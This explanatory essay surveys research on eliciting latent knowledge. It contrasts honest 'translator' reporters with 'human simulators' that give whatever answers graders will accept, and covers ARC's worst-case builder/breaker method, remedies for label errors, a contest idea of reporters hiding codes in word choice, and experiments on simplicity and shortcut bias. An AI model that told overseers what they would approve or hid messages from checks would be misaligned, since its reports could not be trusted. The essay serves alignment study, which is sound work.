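Christiano's "instrumental policy", which gives whatever answer scores best, is broader than human simulation. The two are the same if people write the training answers, but may differ if people grade answers instead, because a grader could prefer an answer more detailed or more flattering than any she would have written.

Christiano describes the instrumental policy as a substitution. Suppose a network predicts the behaviour of a woman called Alice, and someone asks it whether Alice is happy. The instrumental policy replaces this question with the question of which answer the person asking will find most believable. Answering that means predicting observable human behaviour, which the network already does. Training therefore has to add only the substitution, whereas a translator needs new machinery to put the network's model of Alice's psychology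 into words.

Checking answers for plausibility may not prevent human simulation. A network that can only predict Alice's behaviour needs extra bits either to describe her thoughts or to invent a coherent story about them, so a developer might demand coherent answers in the hope that the truth is the easiest coherent story to learn. But a person, or a rule a person has written, decides what counts as coherent. Human simulation already consists of giving whatever answers would pass that decision, so it needs no new machinery for each further check.

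A weak network would simulate human judgement badly, because it would often misjudge what people will approve. Christiano thinks this problem would disappear by the time the network was about as capable as a person. From then on, simulation should score at least as well as honesty, since the network can always give its best estimate wherever people can check.

A network doesn't have to scheme to acquire the instrumental policy. Scheming requires it to plan over long periods and understand how training will change it. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano says that a network can acquire the policy without doing either, and he guesses that simple forms of it will appear much earlier than scheming. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he contrasts a network that is simply disposed to say what people want to hear with one that games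 its training to gain influence.

He did not expect the policy to appear in 2021 systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, though he thought it would eventually be a severe problem. He expected experiments to run into more mundane failures to generalise first. An honest network of that generation therefore wouldn't have refuted him. But his view implies that the risk should grow as networks get better at predicting what their graders will accept.

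*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that optimisation pressure on AI agents doing alignment research will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If training discourages every mistake that reviewers notice, the remaining mistakes are ones they approve. A developer who estimated e by checking ordinary answers could then badly underestimate it for a trained network's answers.

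### Remedies for bad labels

ARC offers several replies in its appendix on data errors, and Christiano suggests some of them in his own posts. The first is to make the training objective more forgiving. If a reporter has to reproduce human answers exactly, every arbitrary feature of those answers, down to the wording, acts as an error that a simulator can predict and a translator can't. ARC suggests generating an alternative A′ for each answer A, and giving A a loss of 1 if a person judges it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should almost never be unambiguously worse than another answer.

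This doesn't work directly for forecasts. If the diamond does stay in the vault, a forecast of "10 per cent likely to stay" is not clearly worse than one of "90 per cent". ARC avoids this problem by having the predictor fill in one definite course of events and the reporter answer questions about it. A developer may also need ordinary training on human answers for other reasons, such as keeping the system competitive, and Christiano says the scheme would have to change to allow for this.

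The more forgiving objective removes the mistakes that people make hesitantly but not the ones they make confidently, and a person who watches hacked footage of a diamond on its pedestal has no reason to hesitate. It also gives both reporters the same loss on every question that people decline to judge. On those questions, inductive bias again determines which reporter training favours, and reuse favours the simulator.

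To reduce the confident mistakes, ARC proposes training an AI critic that points out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The critic could often leave people unsure, as long as enough clear cases remained. Some schemes might need error rates as low as one in a billion, and Christiano and colleagues think people could be that confident about some questions, especially with help. They also expect the critic's task to be fairly easy, because an AI that can predict events, human judgements and the truth must have a clear picture of where human inference goes wrong.

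However, a critic that has this picture may not share it. If people reward the caveats they find convincing, the critic, like the reporter, could learn to say what people will accept instead of what it knows. A sufficiently capable critic might also be able to make people doubt anything. ARC acknowledges this and hopes that other techniques, such as debate between AI systems, will guard against it. Christiano's version asks the network to explain why a labeller erred, so that people need only recognise the explanation as plausible. He admits that training wouldn't penalise a network for inventing such explanations and relies on inductive bias to favour a network that doesn't invent them, so this remedy for bad labels depends on having already solved the problem of inductive bias.

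Systematic human error is also a problem for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and people judge the points that decide the argument. These people may be wrong on some questions without anyone knowing which. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes letting the debater attacking a claim rewrite the human answers to a small fraction ε of possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers in a fraction of that size are wrong.

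The guarantee holds if people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might err on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but on most of the strange questions that trained debaters learn to ask. UK AISI leaves open how to choose between these two ways of counting. It is also not obvious how to estimate ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. A reply beneath the post suggests putting more effort into getting better answers, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. The reply concedes that the second method would set ε according to what is competitive rather than what is safe.

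Needing fewer labels would also help. In the invented example, with 10,000 labels and a 1 per cent error rate, the translator would need only about 808 extra bits to account for the errors, far below the simulator's extra 50,000. Under ARC's stricter standard, a developer who needs 10,000 labels must keep the error rate well below one in 10,000, so that there are probably no errors. But the easiest way for a reporter to learn from few examples is to share parameters with the predictor, and this may give it access to a ready-made model of people. Christiano and colleagues warn against such sharing for this reason. They also expect the reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the translator is complicated compared with the predictor.

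Another possibility is to find the bad labels after training. If a few examples turned a translator into a simulator, they should have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers questions where a translator and a simulator disagree. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given answer, might identify these examples, and people could then check their labels more carefully or discard them. This method requires the developer to already have some questions on which the two reporters disagree. It also works better for a handful of damaging labels than for the 10,000 in the table, because none of those would stand out much.

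Yudkowsky would change the learner instead. He suggests an algorithm that keeps everything about User2 in one part of its model and doesn't let the strawberry concept draw on that part, or one that stops the concept from becoming more complex once the AI has learned it well. He worries that the AI could still learn the forbidden rule as some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that in effect predicts User2's reaction. Even so, he says the problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate" for machine learning.

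Christiano's boldest suggestion is to use label errors to penalise the simulator. The developer starts with cases that ordinary labellers get right, then adds perhaps a tenth as many that they get wrong. The correct labels for the added cases come from a slower process that uses more recordings, more people and AI assistance. A simulator of the ordinary labellers mispredicts these labels, so training penalises it. A simulator of the slower process predicts them correctly, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits to specify. His two-stage method would reduce the translator's net complexity to 1,000 bits, so training would favour the translator by 1,000 bits. He calls the assumptions behind these figures "somewhat-heroic", and by the formula above, about 65 systematic errors per million labels from the slower process would cancel the translator's lead.

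## Why worst-case researchers do not rest on what is likely

Researchers use arguments about bits, running time and label errors to predict which reporter is likely to come out of training. ARC's researchers take part in these arguments, but they do not want anyone's safety to depend on the outcome. They hold training methods to a *worst-case standard*, which requires a method to work however the trained network thinks.

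### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, specifying how the predictor and the people who label the data each reason. The builder explains what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then object that the case contradicts itself or that training would produce the good reporter. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

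A reporter trained only on questions people can check could still learn to simulate human judgement, and one trained on the trusted operator's labels could simulate a more thorough person. The builder next gives people AI assistants that help them learn more about the world, so that they can label cases nobody could label before. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less compute to train than a network that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the AI, so people may never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed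 people possible within that limit and miss any tampering that relies on what only the predictor has learned.

To close this gap, the builder uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. The breaker answers that the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the camera footage very well but have no idea how to answer the question.

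The breaker wins only if the network understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The test case also has to hold up under scrutiny. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, then finds that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. He repairs the story by letting the AI use shortcuts for some things while still thinking in concepts unfamiliar to people, and the original difficulty returns.

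In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story of failure is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Another commenter pointed out that the method's strictness depends on what "plausible" means, since a demanding definition would turn it into a study of typical cases. Christiano saw no need for a firm line and was content for the best remaining story of failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously far-fetched. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* likens the game to the ordinary method of philosophy and treats it as cooperative, because the AI safety researchers who play it share a goal.

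### Why "probably" is not an answer

Let w be one way the predictor and the labellers might reason, and p(w) the probability that they reason that way. Let F(w) be the chance that a training strategy then produces a reporter that does not reveal what the predictor knows. The overall chance of failure is the sum of p(w) × F(w) over every w. An average-case argument is an argument that this sum is small. In the worst-case game, the breaker wins by finding one coherent w for which the builder cannot rule out failure, even if p(w) is one in a million.

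A builder who says that gradient descent would probably find the translator may mean that translation will be easier for most of the networks anyone trains. That is a claim about p(w), so the breaker can ignore it. The builder may instead mean that training would find the translator in the breaker's own test case, because translation is shorter or quicker there. The rules allow this reply, but the breaker can then change the case, for example by enlarging the predictor until translation takes longer.

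The burden of proof also falls on the builder. If both reporters fit the labels equally well and nobody knows which one training would select, ARC counts the strategy as defeated until someone gives a reason it would not fail. An average-case forecaster might instead call the odds even.

### ARC's reasons

ARC plans for the worst case mainly because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail quickly once they surpass people in important areas. Christiano and colleagues expect such failures to be hard to study in advance, and fear that clear warnings may come only when the danger is close, especially if AI progress is rapid. Human simulation would be particularly hard to notice, because if a new generation of networks switched from translating to simulating, its answers to every question developers could check would stay the same.

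Experience with existing networks is also evidence about p(w) for those networks, but p(w) may change as networks grow. An argument that covers every w would not require predicting that change.

The worst case can also be quicker to study. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice. ARC says it can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Simple imaginary cases also let researchers examine problems that current networks may be too weak to show.

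Christiano compares the aim to computer security. If opening a compressed file could make a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, we would expect a competent programmer to be able to prevent this, whatever the facts about compression. He accepts that software is insecure unless programmers take extensive countermeasures. His intuition is that a builder who understood machine learning well enough could likewise rule out an AI that strategically deceives its owner.

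Studying the worst case does not require a pessimistic forecast. In the same discussion, Christiano said that the new alignment methods he hoped for might remove 25 to 50 per cent of the total risk. More of his disagreement with a pessimistic critic came from his view that improvised methods were much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. He could therefore believe that improvised methods might well be enough and still spend his time on cases where they fail.

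### Testing a method on an imaginary network

The breaker's favourite test case is a predictor that does inference in a Bayes net, although Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to use shortcuts, correlations and different models for different situations. A method that has to work however the network works must also handle this case. They would find it odd if a reporter worked for messy networks but failed in this simpler case, where we can at least describe what an honest reporter should do. They also tried other simple cases, including deduction in formal logic, and found similar counterexamples.

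Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he has not seen an alignment method whose success depends on the network being complicated. In a large and messy network, researchers are more likely to find some neuron they can understand but less likely to understand every part, and a safety method may need the whole network to behave well.

This is a good defence of using the test case to reject guarantees, but it gives much less reason to expect failure in practice, because real networks may have helpful features that the imaginary one lacks. For instance, a network trained on human text may store the concept of a diamond where a reporter can easily find it. Christiano's method allows for such facts. If he can't defeat a story of failure, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that excludes it, and he says he would be thrilled if a method depended on quantities that researchers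 could measure. A builder could assume that networks store human concepts accessibly, and experimenters could check whether they do.

### Concessions and two estimates

ARC's researchers agree with the optimists on several points. They find it "prima facie plausible" that training on easy questions would be enough, and they consider a deep mismatch in physics unlikely. If there were one, they think that people would have an unusually good chance of learning the AI's physics through ordinary science, and that suitable penalties would probably select the translator fairly easily. They also consider it plausible that AI systems will think mostly in familiar concepts, but say that nobody knows enough to be confident of it. After trying several penalties on bad reporters, they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

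Christiano gives estimates of about 50 per cent for two different questions. In the 2021 work with Cotra and Xu, he gives perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge is possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he considers how an existing kind of network would behave, and gives "maybe ~50%" for a strong positive result in his proposed translation experiment, which would test whether a language model's honesty extends to kinds of question left out of its training.

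Whether the experiment succeeds does not determine whether a worst-case solution exists. Neither figure is the probability that gradient descent will find a direct translator in a powerful system. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent, but added that this depended heavily on what counted as negative. Christiano replied that for a method meant to scale indefinitely, the threshold is roughly that answers reflect "everything the system knows". A model could improve greatly on the questions left out of training and still fall short of that.

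### A plan for an emergency

Christiano and colleagues also say that if someone gave them a powerful AI and far too little time to prepare, they would train many reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter which does well in training but fails elsewhere is probably doing something like human simulation. So if one reporter raises an alarm that a person would not have raised, it deserves attention even when the others disagree. This reasoning fails if developers train any reporter to say alarming things or simply to differ from the others.

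Training would penalise some reporters for being long or slow, some for waiting for the predictor's late conclusions, and some for working equally well with many other predictors. A human simulator is vulnerable to the last penalty because it needs little from the predictor except the forecast video. ARC would collect labels from people likely to make different mistakes and add a small set prepared with extreme care. It would also add questions that are hard to answer by simulation but easy for a reporter that knows what happened. Some of the reporters' training data would be kept from the predictor, so that the predictor could not infer with certainty what the human evaluators were capable of.

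Some invented numbers show why variety matters. If each of ten reporters has an even chance of missing a theft, and they miss thefts independently, all ten will miss the same theft about once in a thousand times. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that some shared feature of their training turns them all into human simulators, the chance of a miss stays at 20 per cent or more, however many reporters are added. Heeding every alarm also means rejecting safe actions. If 50 reporters each object independently to 1 per cent of safe actions, about 40 per cent of safe actions will draw at least one objection.

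ARC thinks this plan might well cope with ontology mismatch, but would "almost certainly break down" for large networks that carry out learned optimisation. A network does this when it runs its own process of search or learning, for example by building a new model of part of the world while it works. ARC worries about optimisation that recreates the original problem inside the network. The new model may contain knowledge that the outer network cannot put into human terms, so a reporter that perfectly translates the outer network's concepts could still miss it. Christiano and colleagues hoped to apply a solution for the outer network to the inner one, but had no tested way to do so. They were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50 per cent or only 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

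The plan relies on what is likely, because it assumes that at least one of many imperfect reporters will notice a given problem. The builder may not make that kind of assumption in the game. ARC's researchers therefore do use average-case reasoning when they ask what to do without a solution, but they apply their worst-case standard when they judge whether a proposal counts as a solution.

### Whether the standard is any guide to risk

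One entrant in the prize contest objected to the worst-case standard in reviewing ARC's announcement. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster, and was not convinced by ARC's reasons for using a different standard. ARC could have said, for instance, that a proposal improved the chance of getting a direct translator by about 2 per cent. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

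The emergency plan partly answers this, since it shows which methods ARC would use under pressure. Christiano and colleagues also argue that searching for a worst-case solution is useful even if the search fails. Developers can watch for the failures described in the counterexamples, and they can still turn to a defeated strategy if experiments show that existing methods are failing. These are good reasons to do the research, but a strategy's defeat in the game doesn't show how often it would fail in practice, which a developer choosing between two imperfect methods still needs to know.

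The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest that ranked proposals by what would have to be true for them to fail, without estimating how likely those conditions were. It gave prizes to 32 of 197 proposals, although it had counterexamples to the main families of proposals it described. Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. The judges thought this was almost always possible, so proposals open to it received only an honourable mention. Better proposals removed the freedom to choose words, so the reporter would have to hide its code in invented facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, while keeping its whole story consistent. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption about the world that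 a reporter could do this efficiently, so it gave these proposals prizes.

The game may also lead researchers to focus on very unusual cases. A penalty on long reporters can fail if the predictor is large enough, and a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors can fail if the predictor is simple to describe. To defeat both penalties, the breaker needs a predictor that is huge but simple to describe, such as one that applies a few physical laws to every atom. After several rounds, researchers could be working on a combination of conditions that no real network meets, and they might reject a method that would work on every network anyone builds.

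Christiano accepts that one could try to get a lot of useful work from AI before today's methods of supervision break down, but he wants to know whether a method that never breaks down is possible. In *My research methodology* he recommends doing theoretical and practical work in parallel, partly because he sees perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only experiments matter. He expects practical work to need far more investment than theory even if the theory succeeds.

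Others told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He called feasibility one of his biggest concerns, but he was optimistic partly because, in his experience, researchers surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or learn why they can't. Even an impossibility result would be some consolation if it identified what a working method has to assume. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues is a modest result of this kind, since it implies that a guarantee needs something that makes training prefer the honest network.

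### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers agree with one another. A translator's answers should agree because the predictor has a consistent picture of the world, whereas a simulator has to search for a consistent story. ARC later worked towards a general method for explaining networks' behaviour. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, criticised this programme in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

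Some of what a network does has no deeper explanation. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the man's name. A method for explaining networks has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "this model always behaves well when asked", it could miss a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts the method should accept. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he wrote that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood its basics after more than a year. He allowed that ARC's work might still produce a useful practical technique.

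In 2025, an ARC researcher replied that several of the objections were serious and, after further discussion, conceded that ARC could not avoid this objection in any realistic application. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer. ARC now aims to explain everything a network does in a purely computational setting, such as a game of chess, and to take as given only simple facts about data that come from outside. If a chess-playing network becomes 96.2 per cent less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC wants to derive that figure from the network's workings more accurately than anyone could by playing out a set of games. It hopes that the explanation for a network with a trillion parameters would be roughly as large as the network itself.

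The researcher called the new answers more falsifiable and thought this was good because ARC would succeed or fail sooner. ARC had not yet explained networks in this way, even in purely computational settings. The researcher added in the same comment that ARC's work is meant to show developers how to align AI systems of the current kind, but not to guarantee anything about the systems those AIs might build.

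## What decides between rules that fit the same data

Both sides count bits on the assumption that each extra bit in a rule's description halves its starting probability. Experiments on small networks support something close to this. But in other experiments, where two features of the input predict the label equally well, networks rely more on the feature that is easier to extract, which may not give the shorter rule.

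### The bias towards simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured the bias of a small network before any training. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so the function a network computes can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination, and there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some appeared many times, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude.

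The frequent functions were simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a list keeps repeating patterns from earlier in the list. If K(f) is the measured complexity of a function f, its probability roughly obeys the bound

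P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave a similar pattern. So did a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

These results left open whether the bias makes networks generalise well, because nobody had found a way to change it much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that a wider spread of initial parameters weakens the bias considerably in networks of a certain kind. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other half. On simple targets, networks with the strong bias did much better than networks with the weakened one.

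Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the complex functions together outweigh the simple ones unless the probability of each function falls about as fast as 2^(−K). The probability did fall that fast in the strongly biased networks.

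Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex a function gradient descent would find by multiplying the probability of each level of complexity before training by how well functions at that level fit the data. Under this calculation, training doesn't change the relative odds of two functions that both fit the training labels perfectly. This gives some experimental support to a step that optimists and pessimists both rely on when they compare the lengths of the two reporters.

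We learn much less from the experiments about which reporter is simpler. They measure the complexity of a whole function in a network that starts from random parameters, whereas the dispute is about how much complexity a reporter adds to a predictor that has already learned a great deal. Any function in the toy system also fits in 128 bits, while Christiano's illustrative gap between the reporters was 9,000 bits. The strongly biased network tended to learn functions simpler than its target. If honest reporting is complicated and the labels don't require it, we might expect training to find something simpler that also fits.

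### Where the bias does harm

The strength of the bias depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney and colleagues used a second training process to design activation functions for particular tasks, keeping whatever helped freshly initialised networks do well on data they had not trained on.

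The new activation functions barely improved on ReLU for classifying images. They helped more on tasks that need sharper or more irregular rules, such as predicting a number instead of a category, classifying rows of a table, and modular arithmetic. The networks that did better on these tasks had generally learned more complex functions. A bias towards simplicity is therefore a good default but can be wrong for some tasks, possibly including honest reporting.

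One of their experiments resembles the choice between two reporters. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. An ordinary ReLU network learned to use only the digit. When the researchers made the digit random, so that only the photograph predicted the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With an activation function designed for the photographs, the network relied on them more, but it still did worse than one trained on images where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, it came to rely mainly on the digits again.

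To design that activation function, Teney and colleagues needed some images in which the digit and the photograph disagreed. A developer who wanted to steer a reporter towards the truth in the same way would need correctly labelled cases in which people are wrong, and the training data lacks such cases.

### Two features that predict the same label

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this kind of choice with images of coloured, textured shapes. In some datasets shape and colour predicted the label equally well, and in others shape and texture did. After training a network, they tested which features it still represented using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations.

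Between two features, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture in their representations. Before training, a probe could also read colour most easily and texture least easily. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to read than it was before training, even though that feature predicted every label.

In another experiment, one feature was harder to compute than the other. The input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, but the hard feature, in the second half, required an exclusive-or, which a single layer cannot compute. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network used the hard feature when the easy one matched the label only half the time. When the easy feature matched 80 per cent of the time, the network preferred it, even though it was still less reliable than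 the hard one.

This preference is hard to explain by description length alone. With 256 training examples, a learner limited to one feature would need about 65 more bits to account for the labels with the easy feature than with the hard one. To minimize total description length, it should choose the easy feature only if the hard one took at least 65 more bits to specify, and an exclusive-or doesn't seem to need that many. So the rule that gradient descent learns most easily may not be the one with the shortest description.

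In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature gives the right label. Availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify, such as being easy to extract from the input. They built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, a reliable "core" feature and a less reliable "shortcut". They could make the shortcut more available by increasing its effect on the input.

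They then measured how far a trained network's decisions followed the shortcut instead of the core feature, and subtracted the same figure for the statistically best classifier. This gives a "shortcut bias" between −1 and +1, where zero means the network relied on the shortcut as much as the best classifier did. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. Networks still preferred the shortcut when its predictivity was 0.85 and the core feature's was 0.9, provided the shortcut was amplified enough. The bias reached 0.53 when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks without nonlinear activation functions had little.

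They also derived a formula for a simplified, very wide ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far its average value shifts with the label. The core feature's predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and the shortcut's 0.85 to about 1.04. By this formula, the shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification to overtake it.

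### Truth and belief as the two features

In the vault, the two features could be "the diamond is there" and "a person would believe the diamond is there". If people label only what they can check and make no mistakes, both have a predictivity of 1, and availability decides which one the reporter uses. These experiments suggest that training will produce something like a direct translator if the truth is easier to read from the predictor's internal state, and a human simulator if what a person would believe is easier to read.

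The experiments also weaken the argument that systematic label errors must favour the simulator once there are enough labels. The formula from Hermann and colleagues does not include the number of labels. Suppose human belief predicts 99.9 per cent of the labels and the truth predicts 99 per cent. The truth would then have more influence on the network if it were amplified more than about 1.33 times as much as belief. This is only an illustration, since the formula describes an artificial dataset and a network that need not fit every label. A network trained to fit every label would have to learn the mistakes in them, by modelling people or by memorising exceptions. Still, if the truth is much more available than belief, a reporter might stay mostly honest at error rates where the bit count favours the simulator.

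But availability could also favour simulating human judgement. If a developer added corrected labels for cases that people get wrong, as Christiano suggested, the truth would predict the labels better than human belief would. If human belief were sufficiently more available, the network could still keep using it, just as Hermann and Lampinen's network relied more on the feature that was right only 80 per cent of the time.

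Measuring availability in advance may be difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a measure that rises with a shortcut's correlation with the true label, so it does not cleanly separate availability from predictivity. The measure can also miss one shortcut when the network learns another sooner. A reporter could have several shortcuts, such as predicting what a hurried labeller would say or what a careful one would say, and a developer who ruled out the first might overlook the second.

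### Reporters that are neither

A real network might learn a mixture of the two rules. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes one way this could happen in its account of the prize contest. Some entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors and penalising each reporter for differing from the one before. If the first reporter translates, continuing to translate might always be a smaller change than switching to simulation. ARC compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

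ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for example, it might start by modelling every cell and later learn to model whole moving patterns as well. The existing translator does not cover the new method, and adding a human simulator for it may be easier than adding a second translator. The reporter would then translate what the predictor represents in the old form and simulate human judgement about what it represents in the new one.

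Mixtures could also arise if the truth is easier to read from the predictor on some topics and human belief is easier to read on others. One reason to expect a single rule instead is that the network then doesn't have to learn when to switch, and networks in the two-feature experiments did mostly commit to one feature. But those networks had only one task. If mixtures are common, a reporter's honesty about one topic is weak evidence of its honesty about another.

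*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post about eliciting latent knowledge, argues that the human simulator is only one example of a wider class of reporters, which reason from the predictor's inputs without using what the predictor has computed. Such a reporter need not aim for answers that people would approve of. If the labels contain no mistakes, the post argues, "work out the answer" is at least as natural a rule to learn as "predict what a person would say", because both require the network to learn to reason roughly as people do.

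On this view, the reporter would be unable to recognise undetectable tampering because its training on questions that people can answer never taught it to answer harder ones. The post's prediction that it would generalise only slightly beyond its training questions seems too confident. A reporter that reasons in its own way might use clues that people overlook, and it could get better at this as networks improve. It would also make different mistakes from people, so an experiment that tests only for human mistakes could wrongly classify it as a translator.

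ARC describes another reporter that looks even more like a translator. To discourage human simulation, a developer might reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. A reporter could earn this reward by working out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then picking one using some irrelevant detail of the state as a random number.

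Suppose a person knows that 100 of 1,000 apparently safe diamonds are missing. The random reporter would announce 100 thefts, but on average only 10 would be real. Its answers would depend on the internal state and give the right total number of thefts, but they wouldn't help identify which diamonds were missing. Ordinary training on labels doesn't push a network towards this behaviour. The example is mainly a warning against trying to detect translation by checking whether a reporter's answers depend on the predictor.

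A more general objection applies even to a reporter that consults the predictor and never misstates what it finds there. To translate, the reporter needs a dictionary that matches words such as "diamond" to quantities inside the predictor. The labels determine only which sentences should come out true, and many dictionaries may produce that result. One might match "diamond" to something that happened to accompany the diamond in every training example. In an extreme case, the reporter could predict what a person would say and then construct a dictionary that makes that answer true.

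How serious this objection is depends on how much freedom the reporter has. If it can pick only one of a million yes-or-no quantities, and each matches a given label by chance half the time, the chance that at least one wrong quantity fits 40 labels is about one in a million. But a reporter that can combine 4,000 internal quantities with any weights can usually fit any 4,000 labels, true or false. More labels and a bias towards simple rules should eliminate most accidental dictionaries, but they will not eliminate one that matches "the diamond is there" to the predictor's representation of what people believe. So the objection shows that making a reporter use the predictor is not enough to make it honest, though it does not show that a strange dictionary is likely.

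### From toy networks to pretrained models

Most of these experiments train small networks from random parameters. A developer today would more likely fine-tune a large model already trained on a huge amount of text, which is a very different starting point. Teney and colleagues cite work that finds a simplicity bias in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but their own experiments use much simpler networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their later paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases "well beyond just simplicity".

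The finding most likely to carry over is that a network relies more on features that were already easy to decode from it before training. In a network with random parameters, which features are easy to decode depends on the architecture and the form of the input, while in a pretrained model it should depend mostly on what the model learned to represent during pretraining. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters fairly little, which gives existing features a further advantage over new ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends the experiments with coloured shapes and finds that the order in which a network learns features also affects how it represents them. If this holds for language models, features learned early in pretraining could have a lasting advantage.

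Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence from pretrained networks, though only for images. They trained networks to identify birds in photographs where the background also tended to predict the kind of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive power justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them rely on the bird more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same effect, so pretraining did not remove the preference for available features. Hermann and Lampinen add that pretraining may suppress features a later task needs. If so, the truth could be hard to read from a model even if the truth predicted every label.

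The numbers from the toy experiments do not apply to language models. Nobody can say what amplifying a feature 64 times would mean for a model's representation of whether a diamond is in a vault. We also cannot infer from experiments with colours and shapes whether truth or belief will be easier for a reporter to read. In a language model, that depends on whether pretraining has produced separate representations of what is true and what people think, and on how accessible each is to the reporter.

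## Whether networks represent truth separately from human belief

Researchers have found that language models contain information about both what is true and what people believe, sometimes in the same part of the network. Which of the two is easier to extract varies with the model and the prompt. Nearly all the truths researchers have tested are already known to people.

### What a probe can show

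For each word or part of a word it processes, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Let φ(x) be the list for a statement x. The usual probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

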